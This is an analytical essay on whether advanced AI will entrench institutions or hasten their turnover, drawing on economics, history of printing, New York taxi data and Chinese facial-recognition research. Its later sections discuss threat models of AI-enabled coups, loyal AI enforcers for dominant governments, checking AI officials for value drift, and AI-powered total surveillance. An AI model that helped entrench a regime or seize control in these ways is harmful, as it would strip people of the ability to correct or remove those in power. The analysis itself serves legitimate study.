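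In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) thinks they rely on an extreme case, in which income from work eventually shrinks to almost nothing as a share of the total. This requires either that machines be perfect substitutes for people in every task or that the return on capital stay above what savers demand no matter how much capital there is. Albrecht says they skip the case in which capital owners' share of income rises from 30 or 40 percent to perhaps 70 percent and then stops. Workers could then still save money and buy shares, and some could presumably still start firms.

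Albrecht also points out that rapid progress makes existing machines obsolete. If an investor wants a 5 percent return on a $100,000 robot that loses 10 percent of its value in a year, the robot has to earn $15,000 that year. If better robots arrive so fast that it loses 40 percent, it has to earn $45,000. Obsolescence is therefore a bigger threat to specialised fortunes than to diversified ones. It is a serious problem for someone who owns only last year's robots, but an investor who also owns shares in the maker of next year's robots gains on the shares while losing on the old robots.

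Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that key assumptions in these debates often go unstated. Wealth and power often don't go together, contrary to one assumption that matters here. A person with a thousandth of a company's shares, for example, cannot direct the company. When one firm overtakes another, power may therefore shift from one chief executive to the other even if both firms have the same shareholders.

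Political power could also stay separate from wealth. Trammell and Patel think a democracy could survive full automation if people planned for it, and could then tax capital heavily. In one respect this would be easier than now, because the government would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage them to work. The main difficulty is that investors can move their capital abroad.

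### How rivalry between states could end

This kind of competition between governments would become much harsher. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its taxes, the investor puts all new investment into the other. The low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade at a 5 percent return, but within a year at a 100 percent return. A government might therefore have to change an uncompetitive tax law within months, as the skeptical case would predict.

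But the country that won this contest might not have serious rivals for long. Trammell and Patel think it could soon outgrow the rest of the world combined. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import equipment and know-how that make their workers more productive. If machines did all the work, each country's income would depend mostly on how much capital it started with. Oil has helped the Gulf states attract American data centres, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of the world's income.

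Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is more likely to survive than other sources of change, because technology would not obviously stop governments from attacking one another or threatening to attack when they negotiate. But he thinks this competition might end too, in ways that overlap with those MacAskill describes in his Forethought essay.

A small lead could become decisive. According to Karnofsky, whoever first develops AI that automates research, even by a few months, might soon be the equivalent of several centuries ahead. MacAskill expects one country or coalition to become far more powerful than all the others, because accelerating growth would make a given lead worth more and more. The table below shows the effect for a rival four months behind, like the recent open-weight models, and for one seven months behind, Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap between Chinese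 and American models since 2023.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage over a rival 4 months behind | Leader's advantage over a rival 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

The doubling times are only illustrative, and the table assumes the rival stays the same number of months behind. If copying sped up too, so that a four-month lag shrank to ten days by the time capability was doubling every month, the leader would still be only 1.3 times as capable as the rival. The evidence so far is mixed. The top model now keeps its lead for much less time than GPT-4 did, but open-weight models have not moved closer to the frontier.

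The American lead in AI looks bigger when measured by chips than by models. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned. But a country far behind in AI may still have nuclear weapons. To dominate it, the leading country would need a way to disarm it or defend against it, and a larger economy does not automatically provide one.

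Great powers might also see the danger of a decisive lead and divide up resources before anyone wins. Karnofsky imagines that they could split the galaxy and commit never to enter one another's territory. In 1494, Spain and Portugal similarly agreed on a line dividing newly discovered lands outside Europe. France, England and the Netherlands, which had not agreed to the line, later ignored it.

Schliesser objects that the lock-in argument depends on agreement among great powers. He quotes a premise from the research MacAskill cites, in which a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution that can defend itself. Schliesser says this amounts to near world peace, and that expecting it is utopian when climate change is putting countries under growing stress.

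This is a good objection to lock-in by treaty, but a country with a decisive lead would not need its rivals' consent. MacAskill argues that if one country or a world government became dominant, it would no longer face outside pressure to change, even if it were not a dictatorship. He admits that a world dictator could later give up power, but thinks a dictator may well try to entrench it instead.

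Conquest could also stop without any agreement if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways around them. He thinks the advantage might become permanent, especially in space, once there were no new weapons left to invent. He estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would use only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours. Countries or companies could therefore start claiming star systems soon after AI caused an explosion in technology. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets there first could keep them indefinitely, or the richest bidders could if governments auctioned them instead.

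If conquest ended, borders would stay where they are, but most of what happens inside them could still change. Few countries have disappeared through conquest since 1945, yet constitutions do not last longer than they did before, so there is little reason to think that ending conquest would be enough to make institutions last. People could still copy a neighbouring country's laws, or move there, unless their own government prevented it.

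### What competition selects

Suppose that none of this happens and competition continues forever. The future might still be less open than it sounds. Karnofsky divides possible futures into three categories:

- *Full discretionary lock-in*: a government or coalition can keep whatever features of its society it chooses, indefinitely.
- *Predictable competitive dynamics*: societies keep competing, and the competition favours one kind of actor so strongly that we can predict who will end up with most of the resources.
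- *True dynamism*: important things keep changing in ways that nobody can predict.

When competition is predictable, its outcome is fixed even though rivals keep displacing one another, which is a problem for the skeptical case. Karnofsky thinks the winners might be the most ambitious, hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings, who may do little except strive for resources. He finds a similar picture in Hanson's writing, where the population grows until almost everyone has to work constantly to survive.

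A small advantage is enough to produce this result. Suppose some actors reinvest as much as they can. They start with 1 percent of all resources, and their resources grow 5 percent a year faster than everyone else's. They will have half of all resources after about 94 years and 99 percent after about 188. Firms and governments could rise and fall during this time, but actors of this kind would run a growing share of them.

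Trammell and Patel describe a similar process among investors. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, almost all wealth will eventually belong to people who invest roughly according to the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to risk to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. On a bet that pays even money and wins 60 percent of the time, a Kelly investor stakes 20 percent of their wealth each round, and after 200 rounds typically has about 56 times their starting wealth. Someone who stakes 5 percent typically has about six times their starting wealth, and someone who stakes half has typically lost more than 99 percent of it. Individuals may still gain and lose fortunes, but the people who hold wealth become more alike in how they treat risk, without anyone planning or enforcing it.

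Governments that compete for capital could become more alike too. They might replace their tax laws every few months, but each new law would differ less from the one before and from other governments' laws, until they all had low taxes on capital.

Whether this counts as lock-in depends on what could have prevented it. If competition would have produced the same winners from almost any starting point, the result, like taxation, is persistent but not path-dependent. But people may have a chance to restrain competition and then lose it, which would be a lock-in event.

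Competition may be less predictable than this suggests. The calculation with the 5 percent advantage assumes that one type of actor does best whatever the others do. But a very aggressive country might do well among timid neighbours, badly once they form an alliance against it, and well again after the alliance falls apart. The balance between aggressive and peaceful countries could then keep shifting indefinitely. Diversity can also have sources other than rivalry. Schliesser mentions Max Weber's view that it comes from an advanced division of labour, though it is unclear how much of that would survive if machines did all the work.

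Karnofsky suggests that people might have to protect true dynamism deliberately, with measures that block the other two futures and enforce some diversity or even randomness. But someone would have to enforce those measures against every government and company that wanted to expand without limit, and Hanson's objection to powerful central bodies would apply to this enforcer too. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls this difficulty the "lock-in paradox": we may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

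## Faster turnover of technology

New technology can also make an institution's rules ineffective, even in a country that no rival could conquer, because people design rules around the technology of their time. For example, a law that stops employers from giving workers lie detector tests assumes that the worker has to sit down and take one. If a hidden camera could detect lies from people's faces, employers could get around the law. On the skeptical view, AI will speed up invention, so institutions will go out of date sooner.

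### Hammond's argument

Samuel Hammond makes the fullest case for this premise, with the lie detector as his example. In his second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he argues that society's "technological base is shifting faster than its institutional superstructure can keep up." He compares outdated forms of government to clothes that have shrunk in the wash. He predicts that the US government of 2040 will look as different to us as the government of the 1940s would have to people before the Industrial Revolution.

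In Hammond's first essay, everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that can see through walls and clothes. Houses no longer give any privacy, because people built them for a world where walls block the view. Hammond says people could respond by no longer minding nudity, by lining their walls and underwear with lead, or by setting up an agency to inspect glasses and punish offenders. Only the agency would be a new organization, so the number of inventions is at best a rough guide to how many institutions people will replace.

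It is also hard to predict which institutions a technology will favour. The internet helped protesters overthrow governments in the Arab Spring, but China's leaders studied those revolts and stepped up their surveillance. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AGI could make the state in a free society despotic by improving its surveillance, or could cause it to lose legitimacy to private groups that have AGI. Either outcome would replace today's institutions, as the skeptical case predicts, but a despotic state might then be very hard to remove.

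### Printing and Protestantism

Hammond assumes that AI will be at least as destabilising as the printing press, which he says led to civil wars, uprisings and the rise of the nation-state. Economists have tested the narrower claim that printing helped Protestantism spread.

For *Printing and Protestants* (2012), the economist Jared Rubin collected data on 756 European cities. Johannes Gutenberg invented his press in Mainz in about 1450, and 178 of the cities had one by 1500. Martin Luther published his complaints against the Catholic Church in 1517, and by 1600 a third of the cities were Protestant. The Reformation changed institutions as well as beliefs. When a city accepted it, the clergy generally lost their old privileges and the Church lost its property.

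The reformers used printing to spread their ideas. Luther's writings sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Pamphlets of about eight pages were cheap and easy to hide, and people read them aloud to those who couldn't read. Books were expensive to transport and had no copyright, so printers in each city made their own copies.

But in 1600, 30 percent of the cities with an early press were Protestant, compared with 35 percent of the rest. This doesn't show that printing made no difference or helped the Catholics, because cities with a press were different to begin with. They were larger and more likely to have a bishop, and the Church was one of the printers' best customers.

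Rubin therefore needed something that affected where presses went but had no other connection to religion, and he used distance from Mainz. The early printers were Gutenberg's apprentices or partners, and they kept the recipe for their metal type secret, so printing spread outwards from Mainz. He estimates that a city twice as far away was about 13 percentage points less likely to have an early press. If cities near Mainz also turned Protestant more often than similar cities further away, printing is the likely explanation. To make the cities comparable, Rubin adjusted for their size, bishops, universities and region, and for their distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where the leading reformers worked.

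By this method, an early press made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 44 points in 1560 and 29 points in 1600. The abstract of Rubin's 2014 published version gives only the effect for 1600, as at least 29 points. The effect probably faded because presses spread to more cities and Catholic rulers won some places back.

These effects are very large, but they depend heavily on using distance from Mainz. When Rubin made the same adjustments but simply compared cities with and without a press, the difference was about zero in 1530, 9 points in 1560 and 11 points in 1600. He thinks these figures are too low because they don't fully account for the Church's influence in printing cities. But printing and Protestantism both spread outwards from towns in Germany. Morgan Kelly's work on persistence studies showed how easily two smooth spatial patterns can match by chance,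 so the direction of Rubin's result is more believable than its size.

Printing also only partly explains the spread of Protestantism. Davide Cantoni, in *Adopting a New Religion*, emphasises the calculations of local lords. It was unclear whether the Holy Roman Emperor would tolerate Protestants, so converting was less risky for a lord if a strong neighbour had already converted. Cantoni concludes that the lords' choices mattered more than whether preachers and ideas could reach them. Dittmar and Seabold, in *New media and competition*, find that cities with more Protestant printing also had more institutional change, and that competition among local printers helps predict what they printed. Presses could also serve those in power. After an early glut of unsold books, according to *Print and the Reformation*, the publishers who survived relied more and more on the church and the state as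 customers.

None of this research tests Hammond's larger claim. Rubin studied the religion of cities, and a city could change its religion without a civil war or a new kind of state. Hammond's main example of a war is the English Civil War, which began in 1642, almost two centuries after Gutenberg. He attributes the delay to the number of printed works, which rose sharply only around then, and to Parliament's controls on the press, which all but collapsed in 1643. But the war had already started by 1643, and a great deal else had happened since 1450. Even if Hammond is right, printing would have helped to destroy one order and to build another, the nation-state, which has lasted for centuries.

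### Taxis in New York

Hammond's modern example is ride-sharing. He says taxis went from about 90 percent of New York trips to about 10 percent in five years, which is only partly right. The table shows average daily trips, as reported in the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2018 TLC Factbook* (2018).

| Average daily trips | 2016 | 2017 | First half of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow taxis | 359,265 | 310,950 | 296,295 |
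| Green taxis | 44,892 | 32,166 | 26,029 |
| Large app companies | 253,864 | 435,337 | 600,601 |
| Other car services | 108,092 | 91,462 | 80,259 |
| Taxis' share of all trips | 53% | 39% | 32% |

Taxis in New York still had about a third of the market in 2018, seven years after Uber arrived. The apps' share reached 74 percent in 2019, according to *Number of Monthly Trips by for Hire Services, New York City*. In 2024 the apps provided over 239 million of just over 300 million trips, according to official testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *TLC industry overview and trip statistics* (2025). Allowing for the other car services, that leaves taxis with roughly 13 percent. This is near Hammond's 10 percent, but the official figures don't show a fall from 90 percent in five years. The 90 percent figure is hard to check because the other car services did not all report their trips electronically until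 April 2015.

Taxis' falling share of trips also exaggerates how much business they lost. At first, the apps mostly took passengers from taxis. Schneider (2016) found from the commission's data that yellow taxis provided 60,000 fewer trips a day in January 2016 than a year earlier, while Uber provided 70,000 more. But between 2016 and 2018, the apps gained about 347,000 daily trips while taxis lost only 82,000, so most of the new app passengers had not been taking taxis.

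Many of the old rules survived. Yellow and green taxis are still the only cars that may pick up people who hail them on the street, and the commission still sets taxi fares. The number of medallions, the permits that yellow taxis need, was 13,587 in both 2016 and 2018. These rules lost most of their effect because people with phones no longer had to hail a car.

Hammond concludes that control of the market moved from a public commission to private platforms. The platforms set their own fares, and passengers' ratings now serve some of the purposes of licensing. But the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) describes an agency with considerable power over Uber and Lyft. After the technology weakened the commission's old rules, the city gave it new ones to enforce. A 2018 law lets it limit the number of for-hire cars,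 and it now gives almost all new licences to wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Since 2019 it has also set minimum pay for the apps' drivers. When the companies started locking drivers out of the apps to get around this rule, the commission tightened it.

### Rules that stop working

The green taxis fared worse than the yellow ones. They started in August 2013 and could pick up passengers on the street outside the busiest parts of Manhattan. They averaged 52,694 trips a day in 2015, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2016 TLC Factbook* (2016). By February 2026 they were down to 1,304 trips a day, almost 98 percent below their peak, according to Staten Islander's *NYC Cab Drivers Who Bought Green Taxis See Fewest Drivers Ever* (2026).

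The green taxi scheme still exists, and the commission even licensed 35 more vehicles for it in the year to January 2026. Like the overloaded courts in Hammond's scenario, it would not show up in a count of replaced institutions, although it has almost stopped doing its job. To detect this kind of decline, researchers would have to measure how much people use an institution as well as whether it exists.

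Hammond expects many institutions to decline this way. In his third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration still exists after most cars have become self-driving, but it has little left to do. Other agencies can enforce only a small fraction of their outdated rules, and shoppers put more trust in private companies that use AI to check whether products are safe.

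A rule that people no longer use is different from a rule that nobody can enforce. A green taxi driver who picks up a passenger in midtown Manhattan is still breaking the law, and an inspector can still enforce it. If employers could hide lie detectors, the ban on testing workers would still cover almost all of them, but the government couldn't tell who was breaking it. If an institution includes whatever makes people comply, the ban would have ended even though it was still law.

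Institutions that people stop using can also recover. In September 2025, 3,196 yellow taxi medallions, nearly a quarter of the total, were in storage (AutoMarketplace, 2025, *NYC TLC Market Update*). But yellow taxi trips had risen 20 percent in a year, partly because Uber had begun to pass requests to taxis. It forwarded over 800,000 requests in Manhattan in one month. If the city had scrapped medallions when the apps drew riders away, there might have been no yellow taxis to take those requests.

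### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in about a decade. They see a serious chance that AI far smarter than humans will arrive within ten years. The challenges they say it would bring include new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and races to grab resources in space.

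AI could speed up research by greatly increasing the number of researchers. It takes decades to raise and train a human scientist, but a company can copy an AI scientist as soon as it has the chips. Suppose AI systems initially do as much research as all human scientists together, and their output doubles every year. After seven years they will have done 127 years' worth of research at the present human rate, and after ten years 1,023 years' worth. Discoveries tend to get harder, but even if each one took ten times as much effort as now, the decade would still produce about a century's worth of discoveries at the present rate. A more serious problem is that some experiments take a long time no matter how many scientists are available. Researchers who want to know whether a drug is safe after five years have to wait five years, unless they find a way to predict the result.

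If invention does become ten times as fast, the effect on institutions depends on whether they change at a steady rate per year or per invention. The following table starts from the 19-year median life of national constitutions and uses the earlier hypothetical rates, in which new technology causes 0.5 percentage points of a total replacement rate of 3.65 percent a year.

| If invention becomes ten times as fast and | Replacement rate (percent per year) | Median life |
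|---|---|---|
| institutions follow the calendar | 3.65 | 19 years |
| only endings caused by technology speed up | 8.15 | 8.5 years |
| all endings speed up | 36.5 | 1.9 years |

If institutions still last as many years as they do now, a typical constitution would have to cope with as much invention as used to take 190 years. That would be like using a constitution from 1836 today. This is possible, since the US Constitution is even older, but Americans have amended and reinterpreted it many times.

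A median lifespan of 1.9 years is hard to believe for constitutions. Drafting the US Constitution and getting the necessary nine states to ratify it took about 13 months. At that pace, a country would spend more than half its time drafting and ratifying its next constitution. AI might do the drafting much faster, but most countries hold elections only every few years. People can also deal with many inventions at once. A legislature that expects ten new kinds of vehicle might pass one transport law instead of ten.

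The middle row is the most plausible for institutions in general, but its median of 8.5 years depends on technology causing about 14 percent of endings, as it does in the example. If that share were 5 percent, the median would be about 13 years, and if it were 50 percent, the median would be about 3.5 years. The share is presumably much higher for a taxi licence than for a constitution.

The historical evidence is inconclusive. Constitutions have been shorter-lived since the First World War than before it, which fits the idea that faster invention is the cause, but so much else changed that this is weak evidence. Luther's revolt came 67 years after the printing press, while New York limited for-hire cars seven years after Uber arrived. This could mean that institutions now respond faster, but a city council can pass a licensing law more easily than reformers can break up a church.

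### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect less disruption. They distinguish between inventing a technology, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt it. They expect adoption to take decades in many fields, because organizations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings around them. If AI systems invented a century's worth of technology in a decade, much of it might sit unused, and institutions wouldn't have to respond to that part.

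New York City wants its for-hire cars to go electric, but adoption has been slow, and only 13 percent were electric in February 2026. A common electric model costs about $67,600 to own for five years, compared with $47,600 for a popular hybrid, and some neighbourhoods don't have enough chargers. The US Department of Transportation's modest progress with AI-drafted rules suggests that government offices can be slow to adopt even software.

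But adoption can be fast. Ride-sharing apps had half the New York market six years after Uber arrived, because passengers could use their own phones and drivers could use ordinary cars. AI agents that run on phones could spread as quickly, while robots will probably spread more slowly, as electric cars have.

Slow adoption also gives institutions only limited protection, because it delays the effects of faster invention without reducing them. Suppose people now invent one major technology per decade, and each takes 20 years to become widespread. If the pace of invention rises to one a year, new technologies will still become widespread at the old rate for the next 20 years. After that, one will become widespread every year, a tenfold increase.

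The result is different if people can absorb only a limited number of technologies at once. If the limit is two per decade, endings caused by technology will only double, and the median life will fall from 19 years to about 17 at the invented rates. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seems closer to this version, because a factory owner who is still rebuilding for one machine can't easily rebuild for the next.

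However, Hammond expects AI to spread much faster among private companies than in government. A tax office that still works by hand would fall further behind if taxpayers' accountants all used AI. Slow adoption would protect institutions best if everyone adopted slowly, but if only governments do, their rules could go out of date sooner.

Institutions are one reason adoption is slow. A medical regulator that takes ten years to approve AI doctors also protects the licensing system for human doctors. If adoption stays slow for this reason, that is evidence against the skeptical case, because the old institutions were strong enough to hold back the new technology.

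### Technological maturity

Faster invention might also end the disruption. If the number of major technologies to discover is limited, AI will help people reach technological maturity sooner, and after that no new technology will upset their institutions.

Suppose a thousand years of invention remain at the present pace. At a rate of 0.5 percent a year, new technology would end an average of five of a country's constitutions in that time. If invention became ten times as fast, those five would end within a century and new technology would end no more after that, so the total wouldn't change.

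Technological maturity alone would not freeze institutions, though, because they also end for other reasons. With the invented rates, removing technology as a cause adds only about three years to the median life, the same as abolishing succession. In their Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "technology" in a broad sense that includes new ways of organising society. For all technological change to stop, people would have to run out of important new ideas about how to govern themselves, as well as new machines, and nobody knows whether there is a limit to such ideas.

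A dominant power might be secure against new technology even before technological maturity. Finnveden and his coauthors note that new technology has often changed a society's values by helping some groups more than others. Farming, for example, let people live together in larger numbers, which favoured hierarchical societies over egalitarian ones. But this matters only when the groups are fairly evenly matched. If a government had a hundred times the resources of its strongest opponents, they could compete only with a new weapon that made them about a hundred times as effective and that the government couldn't copy. Finnveden and his coauthors think it implausible that any technology would give a powerless group such an advantage merely because of its values.

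A government without rivals can also reject a technology. While Japan was isolated, its rulers almost completely suppressed guns. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government began to rearm, presumably because it feared a war with well-equipped foreigners. A world government would face no foreign military threat.

A skeptic can reply that no such power exists yet, and that much invention may happen before one does. Some technologies might also let a small group do enormous damage without matching the government's resources. Finnveden and his coauthors say they are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single hack might cause worldwide problems if one government ran everything. Dominance also protects some institutions more than others. A world government could be secure and still have to rewrite its transport laws every few years to keep up with new technology.

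New technology can also change the minds of people inside the dominant institution. The Catholic Church was far richer and better organised than Luther's supporters in 1517, and it had been using the printing press for decades. But many of the preachers who spread the Reformation already held positions in the Church, and they won over their congregations from its pulpits. The Church depended on people who could read a pamphlet and change sides. A government that relied on loyal AI systems might not have this weakness.

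## Enforcement by AI

Many governments have fallen because their own people stopped obeying them, much as Luther's preachers broke with the Church from inside it. Soldiers refused to shoot, officials joined the opposition, or an heir wanted something different. The entrenchment case says that rulers could prevent all of this by giving the work to AI systems that never change sides. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain in their Forethought paper how a government might do it:

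1. Store the intended rules in AI systems that understand them, and keep copies in many places.
2. Staff the police, the army and the administration with systems loyal to those rules.
3. Consult the original system regularly to find out whether the working systems have drifted away from it.
4. Watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival force.

The plan assumes a solution to the alignment problem, the still unsolved problem of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. But Finnveden and his coauthors think that a dominant government would need to solve only a fairly easy version of it. Its AI systems would not have to be smarter than people. The government could ban faster but less reliable systems, so it could spend years testing its own. And a system that enforced a ban on terrible weapons would not have to judge every borderline case exactly as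 its founders would, as long as it stopped flagrant violations.

### Storing and checking the rules

A written constitution gives little guidance on cases its authors never imagined. Finnveden and his coauthors compare it to the Bible, whose authors left too little behind for anyone to work out what they would have thought of dilemmas that new technology has created. An AI system could preserve much more of what an institution's founders thought. While they were alive, it could question them about thousands of edge cases and learn what each rule was for.

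Keeping several copies of the AI system would protect it from accidents. Suppose a government keeps a copy at each of ten sites, each site has a 1 percent chance of burning down each year, and the government replaces any lost copy by the end of the year. If the fires are independent, the chance of losing all ten copies in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. Only a deliberate attack or a worldwide catastrophe could then wipe out the rules. Even a large asteroid might not destroy every copy, because the worst global effect of most impacts is dust that blocks the sun for a few years, and AI systems could run on nuclear power.

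The harder problem is that AI officials have to learn on the job. A system that has run a tax office for 30 years will have learned a great deal that the original version lacked, and some of it may have changed the system's goals. To check, the government could start up an unused copy of the original, explain the situation and ask for its judgment. The answer might depend on how the situation was explained, so the government could give several copies the same facts in different orders and compare their answers.

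Suppose a constitution gives every citizen a vote, and two centuries later the country contains a billion digital minds. The AI system that runs elections would register them, but unused copies of the original system would not. The government cannot tell from this disagreement whether the election system has drifted or has learned something that the founders would have found convincing. A cautious government could side with the unused copies every time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that it could keep its systems away from any argument that makes the copies disagree and, in the extreme case, stop all progress in philosophy and technology to prevent new dilemmas.

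The last step is surveillance. According to Finnveden and his coauthors, a dominant government would have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it and from escaping into space to start again. It might also have to stop some ideas from spreading, but this would matter much less to it than to today's dictators, because the people who heard the ideas would not be running the army.

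The most extreme option is to have an AI monitor every person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain. That is about $88,000 a year per person, or $700 trillion for 8 billion people, around seven times world output that year. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After one decade at the faster rate, the cost would be $2.3 trillion, or about 2 percent of 2022 world output. At the slower rate it would be $117 trillion, still more than 2022 world output. Whether total surveillance is affordable soon therefore depends heavily on how fast hardware improves and how much richer AI makes the world, although a government could probably manage with much less surveillance.

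### Soldiers and officials

According to *AI-enabled coups*, "today, even dictators rely on others to maintain their power." They need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. When hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite units would not storm the Russian parliament.

Replacing soldiers with AI would make this kind of refusal less likely even if the machines were no more obedient than people. Suppose a crackdown needs ten units and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing. If the commanders decide independently, all ten obey only about 11 percent of the time. If copies of a single AI system command all ten, they will probably all make the same decision, so the crackdown goes ahead 80 percent of the time. In the other 20 percent of cases, the ruler loses all ten units.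 Real commanders watch what others do, so the actual difference between human and AI commanders would be smaller. Bullock and colleagues raise a similar worry about civilian agencies, where a model shared by many departments could make the same harmful decision in all of them.

Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to make possible "artificial bureaucrats" that exercise judgment in complicated cases, as human officials do. An agency might become a single AI system that starts copies of itself as needed. This could help legislators, who would no longer have to worry that officials were quietly ignoring them. But it would also leave very few people in control, and an official that can't be punished may be hard to hold accountable.

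Ordinary workers would also lose some of their power, because a ruler with automated factories would not have to fear strikes. Bullock and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Sam van Noort, who argues that a large manufacturing workforce makes democracy more likely because it makes mass protest both more likely and harder to suppress.

However, a government that no longer needs human cooperation is easier to seize. A general who wants to overthrow the president today has to persuade thousands of soldiers to join in, or at least to stay in their barracks. If the army consists of robots, the general may need only to take control of the system that commands them. *AI-enabled coups* names the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try, and warns that they could succeed even in an established democracy. Automation therefore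 lowers the risk of revolt for a ruler who firmly controls the machines, but it may raise the risk of a coup while nobody has firm control of them.

### Succession and ageing

Even a dictator whom nobody can overthrow eventually dies, and the next leader may want something else. But medicine might end ageing, or the dictator might leave power to an AI system, which doesn't age.

Finnveden and his coauthors cite Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule. That estimate is for dictators who can still be overthrown in the usual ways. The following table uses invented risks, chosen so that the first row roughly matches Sandberg's result. In it, dictators who age have a 2 percent chance of dying each year, and those who don't age never die of natural causes.

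| Yearly risk of overthrow | Average rule with ageing | Average rule without ageing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | 12.5 years | 16.7 years | 4 years |
| 0.6 percent | 38 years | 167 years | 128 years |

If AI soldiers cut the risk of overthrow by 90%, ending ageing adds 128 years instead of four. The combined effect of the parts of the entrenchment mechanism is therefore much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

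MacAskill writes in his Forethought essay that if Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate him very closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody interfered from outside.

I doubt that a copy of Stalin would have been a good choice to enforce the Soviet regime's rules. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of the same person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Copies of Stalin would all agree about communism, but each might want to be general secretary. An AI system that cared only about the rules would be safer for the regime than a copy of the person who made them.

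Rulers could also shape the values of those who come after them. MacAskill expects that most future minds will be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule over people designed to approve, and would not need to spy on them. Values could also become fixed without a dictator. Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress also depends on new generations replacing old ones, it would end if a generation passed on its own values exactly.

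Finally, people may become able to edit their own beliefs. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who chooses to become permanently certain, or a party member who proves their loyalty by making it irrevocable. This matters for succession because a ruler who lives for a thousand years could change their mind in that time, and editing their beliefs could prevent that.

### Facial recognition in China

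*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence from facial recognition, a much simpler technology than advanced AI. It studied whether facial recognition helps local governments in China prevent unrest. The study catalogued 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and examined nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

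They first found that when unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works, because the places with the most of it also have the most unrest.

Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather. Protests are more likely in some kinds of weather, particularly on days when there is also unrest elsewhere in the country. They found that the same weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter, and the combination of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by more than half. Cameras without AI had no clear effect.

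AI that local governments bought for purposes other than policing did not noticeably reduce unrest, which suggests that the effect of police AI isn't just a result of better governance in the places that buy it. The main weakness is that the estimate is imprecise. In the basic version, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost no reduction in unrest to a reduction of about half. Adjusting for population makes the estimates slightly more secure.

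Two further results fit the case for entrenchment. A year after police departments bought AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. So the technology replaced some of the people the government relied on. The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of its first contract from a police force in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, many for ordinary businesses. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

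But the study measures protests, not the survival of the regime, and Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability comes mainly from AI. If revolts and coups became a quarter less frequent, as weather-driven protests did, the median life of an institution would rise from 19 years to 20 under the invented rates used earlier in this report. If they became half as frequent, it would rise to between 21 and 22. The facial recognition of the 2010s might therefore have helped an existing government noticeably without much changing how long institutions last.

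Governments may also fail to act on the violations that AI detects. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which a model flagged firms as fraudulent, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the tax department was slow and inconsistent in following up because it had no clear process for acting on the model's warnings. Governments that only buy AI tools will have this problem, though a government staffed by AI might not.

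Citizens will have AI too, and Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race in which people use it to set up complicated financial structures and fake identities, while billions of AI agents generate more activity than officials can follow. Electronic payments, for example, made it harder to run a black market in countries like India, but cryptocurrencies then gave money launderers a new option. The government has the advantage if it can ban everyone else from using the best AI systems, which Finnveden and his coauthors think a dominant government might have to do.

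### Decay

Hanson objects in his Overcoming Bias review that firms and software change even though they don't die, and that individual people change their values over their lifetimes. He also sees many good reasons to doubt that AGI will keep its values in a separate module that learning cannot affect, as some people expect.

Software can decay even when every bit is preserved. A program from 1995 may not run today because operating systems, file formats and hardware have changed around it. Organizations decay for more familiar reasons. A commenter on the Overcoming Bias review mentions founders leaving and trade secrets being lost or diluted.

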